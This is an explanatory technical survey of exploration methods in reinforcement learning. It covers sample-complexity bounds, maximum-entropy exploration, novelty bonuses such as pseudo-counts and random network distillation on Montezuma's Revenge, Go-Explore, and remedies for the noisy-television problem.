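|---|---|
| One reward, known from the start | SAH²/α² |
| Any reward named later: minimum for any algorithm | S²AH²/α² |
| Any reward named later: the algorithm of Jin and colleagues | S²AH⁵/α² |
| Any reward named later: a pure novelty reward | S²AH¹¹/α³ |

Preparing for every possible task therefore takes about S times as much experience as learning one known task. For a single task, the agent needs to know how good an action's results are on average, but for arbitrary tasks it needs to know the probability of each possible next state, because a later reward could depend on any of them. To prove the minimum amount needed, Jin and colleagues use environments in which an action leads to one of many states with almost equal probabilities, and the agent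 has to learn the small differences. In the chain, each action has only one result, which a single try reveals, so the agent doesn't need the extra experience.

The last row describes an agent much like the planner in the chain. It gets a reward of 1 in states where it has tried some action too few times and 0 everywhere else. Novelty alone is enough to guarantee coverage, but the bound proved for this agent is much worse. Later papers reduced the amount of data needed for reward-free exploration. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020), for example, improves on the bound of Jin and colleagues with a simpler method.

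### Visiting states as evenly as possible

An agent can also aim for coverage directly by spreading its time evenly over the states. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, measure evenness by the entropy of the agent's visits:

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

where d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, with earlier steps weighted more heavily by the discount factor. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal. In the chain, ignoring discounting, a random agent spends about half its time in state 0, a quarter in state 1 and an eighth in state 2. This gives an entropy of about 2 bits, the same as four equally visited states. An agent that always advances visits all 20 states equally, for an entropy of 4.3 bits.

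The algorithm builds a collection of policies and picks one at random for each episode. In each round it estimates d(s), how often the current collection visits each state s, and gives that state a reward of roughly −log d(s), a kind of novelty bonus. It then finds a policy that does well on this reward and adds it to the collection with a small weight. A single policy may not be enough, because the states that are rare now will no longer be rare once the agent starts seeking them out.

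Hazan and colleagues proved that in a finite environment the algorithm comes within α of the highest possible entropy after about

S²A / (α³(1 − γ)²) + S³ / α⁶

episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. They assume that the agent can return to a starting state after each episode. For environments too large for a table of states, they also assume a planner that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward and a reliable way to estimate how often the agent visits each state. Those assumptions leave out much of the difficulty.

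Near-maximal entropy doesn't guarantee that the agent has visited every state. If an agent in the chain always turns back just before state 19, its entropy is 4.2 bits, only about 0.1 below the maximum, but it never earns the task reward. The more states there are, the less the entropy falls when the agent misses one. Jin and colleagues calculated that for a closely related objective the error has to be around 1/S to ensure coverage, which makes the number of episodes grow with S⁵. They showed that this many episodes is enough, but didn't claim that it is necessary.

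Hazan and colleagues ran small experiments in three simulations: a car that has to climb a hill, a swinging pendulum and a four-legged robot. In all three, their agent learned to spread its visits over more of the states than a random agent did. In 20 runs with the robot, it reached more distinct positions in a fixed time as the algorithm added policies. These results support the claim about coverage, but they did not test whether the agent then learned any task faster.

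### Very large environments and mistakes that last

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are too large to be useful in most realistic environments. The four-legged robot's state has 29 numbers, and even after Hazan and colleagues compressed it to seven and divided each into 15 or 16 intervals, about 194 million cells remained. In a space that large, most counts stay at zero or one, so the agent can't use them to recognize states similar to those it has already seen. Practical systems for video games use pseudo-counts, which a model estimates from the similarity between screens.

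Theorists have made some progress here by assuming more structure. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* cites a bound for environments in which a fixed set of d features describes the states and actions in a particular linear way. The bound grows with d³ and does not depend on the number of states. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) also deals with linear environments, and finds that learning without a reward is no harder in them than learning with one. These results help only if the designer has suitable features, and the neural networks in most current agents don't satisfy the linear assumption.

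Irreversible mistakes can happen even in a small state space. Suppose every wrong action in the chain drops the agent into a pit. If a fall only ends the episode, the planning agent falls at most 20 times before it succeeds, while the random agent falls about a million times on average. With the bonus β/√N, the agent may fall more than 20 times because it retests actions, but probably far less often than the random agent. In this case, better exploration reduces the number of catastrophes during training, because the agent doesn't have to repeat a mistake many times to learn from it.

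If a fall is permanent, the novelty bonus gives no advantage. Both agents reach the end with probability 2⁻²⁰, because neither can tell the two actions apart until it has tried one. There is a related general theorem about agents that try everything.

Strehl and Littman's guarantee still holds in this case, but it doesn't protect the agent. It compares the agent with the best policy *from its current state*, and at the bottom of a pit with no exit every policy is equally good. An agent that falls on its first step therefore counts as acting optimally from then on. They chose this criterion deliberately because they consider it unfair to penalise a learner for an arbitrary first choice, as in their example where the first action leads permanently to either a rich or a poor part of the environment. This makes sense for comparing learning algorithms, but it leaves out the kind of failure that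 matters most for safety. The theorems for reward-free exploration and maximum entropy avoid the problem by assuming that the agent starts again after each episode.

Even with restarts, coverage and safety can conflict. If one of 20 states is harmful and the agent can visit all of them equally, a maximum-entropy policy spends a twentieth of its time in the harmful state. Unlike a count bonus, the incentive to return there does not fade with repeated visits. The rule for ignoring rare states also depends on all rewards lying between 0 and 1. If the penalty for a catastrophe is a million times as large as the task reward, the designer has to rescale the rewards and make α a million times smaller to keep the same accuracy on the task. The number of episodes in the bound of Jin and colleagues grows with 1/α², so it rises by a factor of at least a trillion.

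Some theory deals with safety during reward-free exploration. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) claims in its title that safety requires almost no extra data. In the chain with permanent pits, however, a count of past visits doesn't give the agent enough information to explore safely. Any safe method would need some information about the actions before the agent tries them, such as a warning sign or a route already known to be safe.

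## Montezuma's Revenge: novelty bonuses in a game with rare points

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of whether novelty bonuses still work when screens almost never repeat, so the agent can't rely on counting its visits to each one. Since 2016, the best average score by a program without built-in knowledge of the game has risen from almost nothing to nearly 200,000 points. But researchers changed several things at once, and the bonus accounts for only part of the rise.

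### Seventy decisions before the first points

The player steers an explorer named Panama Joe through a pyramid whose first level has 24 rooms. Points come only from a few events, such as picking up a key, opening a door or killing an enemy. The first points come from a key in the first room. To get it, Joe has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, jump from there to a platform on the right, climb down a second ladder, run left past a moving skull, climb a third ladder and jump to the key. Any mistake can lose Joe a life. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, estimate that reaching the key takes about 70 decisions, each among 18 joystick actions.

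The deep Q-network (DQN) is a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the value of each action from the screen. In Lintunen and Machado's comparison, DQN averaged 0 points in Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, while the human reference score is 4,753. At 60 frames per second, that is about 39 days of non-stop play, in which the agent made 50 million decisions, one every four frames.

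The key is much easier to find than the end of a 70-state chain, because many different routes lead to it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, note that an agent acting at random picks up the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. In 50 million decisions, a random agent would get the key roughly a hundred times. DQN's score of zero is probably due as much to difficulty learning from rare successes as to difficulty finding them. Some later learners reliably reached about 2,500 points without any special exploration method, so 2,500 is a fairer baseline than zero for judging a novelty bonus.

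### Counting screens that never repeat

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate that also works for new screens. The estimate comes from a density model, which gives every possible screen a probability based on the screens the agent has encountered so far. Their model shrinks the screen to 42 × 42 grey pixels, predicts each pixel from its neighbours above and to the left, and multiplies the pixel probabilities.

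When the agent sees a screen, the model first gives its probability ρ. It then trains on the screen once and gives a new, usually higher probability ρ′. If the model were simply counting, and had seen this screen N times among n screens, the two probabilities would be

ρ = N / n and ρ′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1)

Solving these equations for N gives the *pseudo-count*:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the probability of a screen rises from 0.010 to 0.012. The pseudo-count is then 0.010 × 0.988 / 0.002, or about 4.9, as if the agent had seen the screen about five times. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99, because the model had little left to learn about screens of this kind. A screen the agent has never seen can have a high pseudo-count if it closely resembles familiar ones, for example if only the skull has moved a little.

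The agent then receives the count bonus with N̂ in place of the true count:

bonus = 0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01)

In the example, the bonus is 0.022 for the less familiar screen and 0.005 for the more familiar one. The bonus for a screen with a pseudo-count of zero is 0.5.

Bellemare and colleagues checked their pseudo-counts in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-counts were much lower than the true counts, but they grew steadily with them and ranked rare and common events correctly. They also proved that, for a suitable class of models, the information gain from a screen is never more than 1/N̂. They argue from this that a bonus proportional to 1/√N̂ leads to at least as much exploration as a reward for information gain.

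A version of DQN was trained on Montezuma's Revenge with and without the bonus. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms, while the agent without it had visited two. The average score with the bonus was 2,461 at that point. After 100 million frames it was 3,439, the highest published until then. One run consistently scored 6,600.

The score also depended heavily on the learning algorithm. Bellemare and colleagues had mixed the usual Q-learning update with the actual return from the rest of the episode, which carries a rare reward back to early actions more quickly. When they left out the actual return, the agent with the bonus still explored far more than the agent with no bonus, but its score soon fell. They also tried the bonus with A3C, a method that adjusts the policy directly. This agent averaged 1,127 points after 200 million frames, but only 143 if the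 training treated every lost life as the end of an episode. An agent may therefore reach new rooms without learning to score in them.

*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) then examined how much a better density model would help. According to Burda and colleagues, several methods from this period matched the 2016 result, but none exceeded it.

### A network that copies a random network

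Density models are hard to use when many copies of a game run in parallel. Burda and colleagues proposed a simpler novelty signal, *random network distillation* (RND), which uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change. It turns each screen into a list of numbers that have no particular meaning. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent sees and learns to produce the same numbers. The intrinsic reward for reaching a screen x is the predictor's squared error:

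r_intrinsic = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f is the target and f̂ the predictor. The error is small for screens similar to those the predictor has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. Although this is a prediction error, the predictor doesn't forecast what will happen next. The correct answer for a given screen is always the same, so chance events in the game don't make the task unpredictable.

This could fail if the predictor learned to copy the target perfectly on every screen, including new ones, because the reward would then vanish everywhere. Burda and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros and added varying numbers of examples of another digit. Its error on unseen examples of that digit fell as the number of training examples rose, so the error did measure familiarity.

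In the main experiments, 128 copies of the game ran in parallel. After every 128 steps, the algorithm computed the intrinsic rewards, rescaled them to keep their size comparable over time, updated the policy with PPO, and trained the predictor on the new screens. It did this 30,000 times, for a total of 1.97 billion frames, or just over a year of play.

The agent estimated the value of the two rewards separately. The task return ended at game over, but the intrinsic return continued into the next game, because Burda and colleagues thought an agent that lost all future novelty by dying would become too cautious. If the task return had also continued, the agent could have collected an easy reward near the start, died on purpose and repeated this forever.

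PPO alone averaged 2,497 points, while PPO with the RND bonus averaged 8,152. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms. In a longer run, one agent visited all 24 rooms, completed the first level once, and reached a best score of 17,500.

Several variations show which parts of the method mattered:

- **No task reward.** Agents trained on the RND bonus alone consistently found more than half the rooms, and one found 21. In the best setting, four of five runs reached 6,700 points at some stage, although the agents had no access to the score. They picked up keys because keys lead to new rooms. They didn't keep scoring at this level, because the same actions earned less novelty each time.
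- **Another prediction task.** When the predictor had to forecast features of the next screen, the average score was only 400. The agent moved back and forth between two rooms, where random repeats of its actions made the next screen hard to predict.
- **Discounting.** Raising the discount factor for the task reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score. Doing the same for the intrinsic reward then made it worse.
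- **More copies of the game.** With 1,024 copies, the average rose to 10,070.

RND agents rarely completed the first level because doing so requires saving keys. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key can open any door but works only once. The last room lies behind two locked doors, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points immediately. The bonus for saving the keys was too small to make up for the lost points, so the agents did it only by accident. Burda and colleagues concluded that RND handles local exploration, such as trying out an object, but not plans that require coordinated decisions over a long time.

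*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out that the intrinsic reward eventually disappears because the predictor learns to copy the target well enough, and that the method depends on a good choice of initial random weights.

### Novelty that starts afresh in each episode

A fading bonus causes trouble in a game where the agent must cross old rooms to reach new ones. Once the agent has crossed the first room thousands of times, the bonus no longer rewards it for crossing again. *Never Give Up* (2020) therefore combines RND with a second novelty bonus that resets after each episode.

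At every step, the agent converts the screen into a short code that mainly keeps what its actions can affect. The less this code resembles those stored since the episode began, the larger the episodic novelty. The agent then stores the new code and multiplies the episodic novelty by a factor based on the RND error. It gets a bonus for crossing the first room in every episode, but a larger one for entering a room it has never entered in any episode.

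A single network learns several policies with different balances between intrinsic and task reward, from highly exploratory to purely task-driven. *Agent57* (2020) built on this work with the goal of beating the human benchmark across the Atari games. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021) describes its main addition as a meta-controller that chooses which of these policies to use during training. This choice in effect sets the bonus weight β.

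Agent57's gain over RND in Montezuma's Revenge appears small. HyperAI's leaderboard *Atari Games On Atari 2600 Montezumas Revenge*, a secondary source, lists 9,352 points for Agent57. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Agent57's full training took 90 billion frames, which is about 48 years of play and about 45 times as much as in RND's main experiments. The same paper introduced a successor, MEME, and reports its scores after 200 million and 1 billion frames. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) gives MEME's score in this game as 9,429, so Agent57's extra tens of billions of frames seem to have added few points. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of episodic novelty, because Agent57 and MEME also use different learning algorithms from RND.

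With little data, the combined bonus may not help. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), a re-implementation of Never Give Up scored no points within 50 million steps. This is weak evidence against the method, because the run was short and didn't use the original code.

### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore, which appeared in 2018 and became widely known through papers in 2019 and 2021, doesn't train a policy on a novelty bonus. Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune announced it in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (2018), where they reported that the best previous algorithm averaged 11,347 points and had completed the first level in one of ten tries.

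*First return, then explore* (2020) explains the method as an answer to two problems. An agent that follows a bonus may leave a promising area and forget how to get back to it, which the paper calls detachment. It may also fail on the way back because it keeps trying random actions on a route that allows no mistakes, which the paper calls derailment. Go-Explore avoids both with an archive of states it has visited. It groups similar states into cells and repeats four steps:

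1. Choose a state from the archive, with a preference for promising cells.
2. Return to that state without exploring on the way. The simplest way is to load a saved state of the simulator, much as a player loads a saved game.
3. Explore from there, for example with random actions.
4. Add any state that falls into a new cell, and replace the stored route to a cell if a better one turns up.

Novelty still matters in this procedure, because the archive grows only when the agent reaches a new cell. But the search can continue without a neural network first learning the route to the frontier. The search produces a list of actions that worked in one run. A second phase adds randomness to the game and trains a policy by imitating the best solution, so the policy can cope with small disturbances.

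Without human-provided knowledge of the game, Go-Explore scored 43,791, about five times as much as RND. Given knowledge such as Joe's position and the number of keys he holds, the 2019 version averaged more than 650,000. Its best score of 18 million was about ten times the human world record. At these scores, the number of rooms in the first level is no longer a useful measure, because the agent goes far beyond that level.

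### Results from 2025 and 2026

Mhammedi and Cohan's method, Go-With-Uncertainty, has the highest recent score among methods that use no human demonstrations or detailed knowledge of the game. It runs groups of game copies in parallel, and each copy plays short stretches of mostly repeated random actions. The program then picks as the winner the surviving copy with the most points, or, if several are tied, the one whose screen has the largest RND error. Copies that have lost a life restart from the winner's state. If all of them have died, the program returns them to an earlier state. At regular intervals, every copy in a group moves to the winner's position.

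After 400 million frames of search, the best routes averaged 98,249 points over 100 runs. Mhammedi and Cohan then trained policies with PPO, starting near the end of each route and moving the starting point back as the agent improved. These policies averaged 196,312 points across ten runs, which ranged from 130,501 to 263,111. The game repeated the agent's previous action with a probability of 0.25 at each step, so a policy could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Training the policies took far more frames than the search.

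Lintunen and Machado's Wayfarer plays one copy of the game from start to finish and never loads a saved state. It uses intrinsic rewards to train separate skills instead of adding them to the task reward. One network learns features of the screen that change slowly as Joe moves, which often distinguish areas with few connections between them. For each of five such features, one skill earns intrinsic reward for raising the feature's value and another for lowering it. A separate network, trained only on the task reward, chooses among these ten skills and the ordinary joystick actions. With skills learned in the first room, the agent can reach the key in a handful of decisions instead of the 70 it would otherwise need.

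After 200 million frames, Wayfarer averaged 4,187 points in Montezuma's Revenge, with a median of 5,108 over five runs. In the same comparison, DreamerV3, which learns from imagined experience, averaged 1,829, and Rainbow, an improved DQN, averaged 40. Wayfarer's average is about half of RND's, but Wayfarer used a tenth of the frames. Its score is probably the better guide to what an agent can achieve in limited time when it can't restart from arbitrary states.

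*Beyond Noisy-TVs* also reports that its reward for learning progress, which is similar to Schmidhuber's second version of curiosity, led to non-trivial scores within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

### How much of the gain came from the bonus?

Comparisons in which researchers changed mainly one thing are more informative on this question than the scores of different methods. The methods also differ in their learning algorithms, data and access to the simulator, so comparing their scores cannot answer the question directly.

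| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a pseudo-count bonus to DQN, 50 million frames | 2 rooms | 15 rooms |
| Adding the RND bonus to PPO | 2,497 points | 8,152 points |
| Training RND on 16 instead of 1.6 billion frames | 7,570 points | 10,070 points |
| Giving Go-Explore knowledge of the game | about 43,800 points | over 650,000 points |

The first two rows are good evidence for the bonus. Bellemare and colleagues recorded the rooms from the game's memory, which the agent could not see. Burda and colleagues gave PPO the same discount factor for the task reward with and without the bonus. Their agents that never saw the score also support this conclusion, since novelty was their only incentive to explore. The size of the effect is less certain, because Burda and colleagues found large differences between a set of five runs and a set of ten. These differences arose partly because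 an early choice, such as which way to leave the first room, can decide the outcome of a whole run.

More data helped less than the bonus in this comparison. Training RND on ten times as many frames raised its average score by a third, while adding the bonus to PPO more than tripled PPO's. The longer run also used 1,024 parallel copies of the game instead of 32, so the effect of the extra frames alone may be even smaller. RND still needs a great deal of data to reach these scores.

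**Resets** seem to account for much of the later progress, though none of these experiments varies them alone. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) gives the clearest indication. Its agent had no intrinsic reward and reached 74,500 points by starting games from states in one human demonstration and learning from the game score alone. The demonstration solved exploration, and the resets made each part of the game short enough to learn. Among methods that train on an intrinsic reward and always start from the beginning, the highest score in Mhammedi and Cohan's comparison is about 14,500, for the curiosity method BYOL-Hindsight. HyperAI lists 21,565 for a version of self-supervised network distillation. Both are well below Go-Explore's 43,791, although Go-Explore also had the advantage of searching in a game without random disturbances.

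Even with resets, the search failed when Mhammedi and Cohan stopped using the RND error to choose the winner. Their result suggests that a measure of novelty is essential for deciding where to search, but that training a policy to maximise it may be an inefficient way to get there. The result applies only where a program can save and reload states. This is easy in a simulator but usually impractical with a physical robot, which can't undo a fall by loading an earlier state.

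**Knowledge of the game** made the largest difference in the table, raising Go-Explore's score about fifteenfold. It works well with resets but has achieved less by itself. Burda and colleagues cite earlier programs that scored below the human average even though their designers hand-built exploration bonuses from the game's memory. Methods that try to avoid such knowledge often still contain a little of it. Mhammedi and Cohan's search treats the loss of a life as a dead end, and they added a rule to stop it from exploiting a newly discovered bug in the game.

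Small hints can also distort comparisons between exploration methods. *TopoExplore* (2026) changed how Go-Explore chooses states by adding a term based on the topology of the explored area and a bonus for visual cues such as doors and keys. The combined method improved on Go-Explore in Montezuma's Revenge, but the paper attributes the gain to the cues and finds no evidence in the logs that the topological term contributed. According to the paper, running Go-Explore with the cues alone would settle the question, but nobody has done so.

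## A noisy television and an alarm: when randomness earns the reward

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen moved back and forth between two rooms, because random repeats of their actions kept the predictions wrong. Prediction-error curiosity always carries this risk, because a large error can mean either that the agent has found something it could learn or that the outcome is random. Researchers have tried to reward only the first kind of error, either by changing what the agent predicts or by changing how the reward is calculated from its predictions.

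### Predicting only what concerns the agent

An agent that watches leaves moving in a breeze will never predict every pixel of the next image. If it earns reward for its prediction errors, it has a reason to keep watching, even though the leaves don't affect it. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) sorted everything that can change an image into three groups: things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as another driver's car), and things it doesn't control that can't affect it (such as the leaves). They wanted a curiosity reward that ignores the third group.

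Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) has three parts that train together:

1. An encoder turns each image s into a list of 288 numbers, its features φ(s).
2. An inverse model looks at the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them.
3. A forward model looks at the current features and the action, and predicts the features of the next image.

The intrinsic reward is the squared error of the forward model:

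r_intrinsic = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where s′ is the next image, φ̂(s′) the predicted features and η a scaling factor. The encoder learns mainly from the inverse model's task. To tell that the agent turned left, it has to record how the walls moved across the image. The leaves give no clue to the action, so it has no reason to record them, and the forward model never has to predict them. The inverse model also prevents a shortcut. An encoder trained only to make the forward model's job easy could turn every image into the same numbers.

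Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a maze of nine rooms from the game Doom, where the only task reward was 1 for finding a vest. From a starting room 270 steps away by the best route, the learning algorithm A3C failed on its own but succeeded with either ICM or a simpler curiosity reward based on predicting pixels. They then replaced 40% of every image with white noise. The ICM agent still achieved a perfect score, while the pixel-predicting agent did much worse. From a room 350 steps away, without the noise, only ICM agents ever found the vest. They did so reliably in 66% of runs, but there were only three runs per method.

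The features can also leave out too much. Pathak and colleagues wanted them to include things that can affect the agent, but the inverse model only encourages features that help identify the agent's own action. An approaching car may not help identify whether the agent has just turned or stood still, so the encoder can drop it. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists this as a possible drawback of the method.

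### A television with a remote control

The white noise in Doom did not depend on the agent's actions. Burda and colleagues built a harder test in another maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned a task reward of 1. Agents trained with PPO on the task reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

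The researchers then added a television to the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. They report that this "drastically" slowed learning, but they don't give a single figure for the slowdown. Learning slowed both with features from an inverse model and with features from a random, untrained network. With long enough training, the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

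The inverse model can't filter out this kind of noise. A change of picture shows that the agent pressed the button, so the encoder keeps the picture to help identify the action. But the next picture is random, so the forward model keeps getting it wrong. Burda and colleagues point out that even a perfect model doesn't solve the problem. If the reward is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the outcome, the average reward under a perfect model is the entropy of the outcome. With 100 equally likely channels, every press of the button would earn 6.6 bits, however many times the agent had pressed it before, while a step along a familiar corridor would earn almost nothing.

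The same persistent errors occur when the model is too simple or the agent can't see an important part of the environment, even if outcomes aren't truly random. Burda and colleagues did not see this problem in the many video games they studied, so they built the maze.

RND, the bonus used in Montezuma's Revenge, can have the same weakness even though it doesn't forecast the next screen. *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that train without a task reward, lists it among the methods that can suffer from a noisy television. If every press brings up a picture unlike any before it, RND's predictor hasn't trained on that picture, so its error stays large.

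### Two kinds of uncertainty

A better reward would have to measure how much an observation improves the agent's predictions, rather than how surprising it is. For example, consider an agent with two coins. It knows that the first is fair. The second has either two heads or two tails, and the agent doesn't know which. Its best forecast for the first flip of either coin is 50:50, so both results are equally surprising. But after one flip of the second coin, the agent can predict every later flip, while even a thousand flips of the fair coin don't improve its predictions.

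The total uncertainty about an outcome x is the sum of two parts:

H(x) = I(x; θ) + E[H(x | θ)]

θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, here the type of coin. The first term is the reducible part, meaning how much the outcome is expected to reveal about θ. The second is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew θ. Statisticians call the two parts epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The table adds a third coin, whose fixed chance of heads is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

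| Coin | Total uncertainty, first flip | Reducible, first flip | Reducible, after 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, and the agent knows it | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Two heads or two tails | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Unknown bias | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | about 0.007 bits |

An agent rewarded for its total prediction error has no reason, at the first flip, to choose a fair coin over one with two heads. Later it will choose the fair coin, because only that coin still produces prediction errors. Learning progress, ensemble disagreement and information gain are all attempts to reward only the part of the error that learning can reduce.

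### Rewarding improvement instead of error

Schmidhuber's second version of curiosity rewarded an agent for improvement in its model. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to neural networks. Their learning-progress reward compares the current model with the same model k updates earlier:

r_intrinsic = log P_new(s′) − log P_old(s′)

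Here P_new(s′) and P_old(s′) are the probabilities the two versions assign to the observed next state. For the coin with two heads, an ideal model's probability rises from 0.5 to 1 after the first flip, a gain of one bit. For the fair coin it stays at 0.5, so the reward is zero.

Achiam and Sastry tested plain surprise, −log P(s′), on five simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, and learning progress on four of them. Without an intrinsic reward, the learning algorithm had a median score of zero on all five. Surprise worked well on every task. Learning progress worked on two of its four, and only with k = 1. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill, the model converged so early that all the intrinsic rewards were zero. In Swimmer, the agent seems to have explored too little, so they didn't test learning progress on the fifth task, a harder task that builds on Swimmer.

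These tasks have no randomness, so they show the drawbacks learning progress can have in a predictable environment but not how well it resists noise. The reward also vanishes when a model has stopped improving for some other reason, such as needing more data before it can learn anything. Achiam and Sastry argue that attraction to noise may not matter much in practice if the agent finds the task reward before its model is nearly perfect, but it did matter in the maze with the television.

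### Five models that disagree

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) trains five forward models instead of one. Each starts with different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The intrinsic reward is the variance of their predictions. In an unfamiliar place, the models haven't yet learned what to predict, so they disagree. Where the outcome is random but familiar, they all learn to predict its average, so the disagreement disappears.

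Suppose each model estimates the chance of heads for a fair coin from its own sample of past flips. After 100 flips, the variance of these estimates is about 0.25/100, or 0.0025, and it keeps falling with more flips. The average squared error in predicting a single flip stays at about 0.25.

Pathak and colleagues first checked this on images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The prediction-error reward stayed higher for the 1s even after long training, whereas the disagreement reward fell to almost zero for both. In the television maze, agents rewarded for disagreement did about as well as agents rewarded for prediction error when there was no television, and better when there was one. The disagreement-rewarded agents also did better in versions of Atari games that randomly repeated the agent's actions.

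This is the most direct evidence that a remedy works against the noisy television, but the models need enough experience of the noise for their predictions to converge on its average. *URLB* likewise calls disagreement resistant only where the agent has explored thoroughly. In the coin example, the variance falls in proportion to 1/N, so a very noisy place can remain attractive for a long time. Complicated objects cause similar delays. Pathak and colleagues describe a robot arm that could get stuck playing with a bunch of keys because each key's position is so hard to predict.

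The variance also misses some things worth learning. Suppose a lamp either stays at half brightness or switches randomly between off and full. All five models would predict half brightness in both cases, so the agent would get no reward for finding out which kind of lamp it is. The models also need to differ enough to make different predictions. A version that randomly switched off parts of a single network to create the variation did worse than five separate models.

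### Rewarding what an observation teaches

Information gain targets the reducible part directly. The agent keeps a probability for each possible model of the environment and updates these probabilities after every observation. The usual measure of the change is

r_intrinsic = Σ p(Q) log₂ [p(Q) / q(Q)]

where q(Q) is the probability of model Q before the observation and p(Q) its probability afterwards. On average, this reward equals the first term in the equation for the coins.

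A neural network has too many possible settings for an exact calculation. VIME, a 2016 method, approximates the calculation with a network that stores a range of plausible values for each weight. In Achiam and Sastry's speed test, 15 rounds of training took 6 minutes 21 seconds with VIME, 3 minutes 23 seconds with plain surprise and 1 minute 51 seconds with no bonus. VIME had a higher median score than plain surprise on one control task, learned more slowly on another and ended up about equal on the hardest.

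The 2017 ICM paper reports an average success rate of 46.1% for VIME in the Doom maze, compared with 100% for ICM. This is weak evidence about information gain, because the VIME result came from another paper and used a different learning algorithm. No method in these comparisons computed information gain exactly, so a poor result could be due to the approximation.

Even with better approximations, all three remedies would still reward the agent for learning things that don't help it reach the goal. If the television plays a long film in a fixed order instead of random pictures, the agent can reduce its uncertainty by watching, so it earns reward until it knows every scene.

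### An alarm that may never ring

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, left approximation and training aside and asked what an agent would do if it maximised each intrinsic reward perfectly. In their main example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes:

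- **Inspection** reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the machine's display off.
- **Play** reveals nothing about the alarm but keeps the display on. At each display step the agent chooses one of two digits, and the machine adds one of two colours at random, with odds the agent already knows.

After startup, display steps alternate with alarm steps, which show in both modes whether the alarm is ringing. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first alarm step, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on.

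Viteri and colleagues compare policies by whether the experience from one can substitute for the experience from another. An agent that inspected can reproduce everything a playing agent could have learned by copying the alarm record and generating the random colours. A playing agent can't reproduce the inspection result, because however long it has heard nothing, the alarm might never ring or might still ring later. Its record is the same in both cases, so any rule for guessing the result must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A policy that inspects with probability s has a worst-case error of (1 − s)/2. By this standard, inspection is strictly better exploration, yet many intrinsic rewards lead an optimal agent to skip it.

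| Reward the agent maximises | Best choice at startup | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | Play | Any fixed horizon of at least 64 steps |
| Prediction error | Play | Any discount factor below 1 |
| Empowerment | Play | Discounted, or averaged over time |
| Information gain | Inspect | Any fixed horizon, or any discount factor below 1 |
| Information gain | Either | Undiscounted total over unlimited time |

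### Why the agent skips the inspection

Every observation in the alarm environment is one of four labels. The **count bonus** is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has already seen that label. An agent that inspected sees the same label almost all the time, because the display is off and the alarm is silent. Its bonuses over H steps total at most 2√H + 2. An agent that plays can earn at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4, because it spreads its observations over more labels and each count grows more slowly. Over 100 steps, that is at most 22 for inspection and at least 24 for play, and the gap widens with time. Without a fixed horizon, neither totals nor long-run averages distinguish the policies, because every policy's total is infinite and its long-run average is zero.

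For **prediction error**, Viteri and colleagues used the surprise −log₂ q, where q is the probability that an ideal forecaster gives to the observation. At startup both choices give the same reward, two bits of surprise on average, as with the first flips of the two coins. If the agent inspects, one bit is the answer about the alarm and the other is a random colour. In play mode, both are noise. Each display step after that gives one bit in play mode, from the random colour, and nothing after inspection. Inspection also lowers later rewards from the alarm, because the agent has already learned part of the answer. At the first alarm step the expected surprise is 0.5 bits after inspection and 0.81 bits in play mode. Play therefore gives more reward for every discount factor between 0 and 1, so making the agent more patient does not change its choice. A second reward based on forecasts, −q,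 gives the same result.

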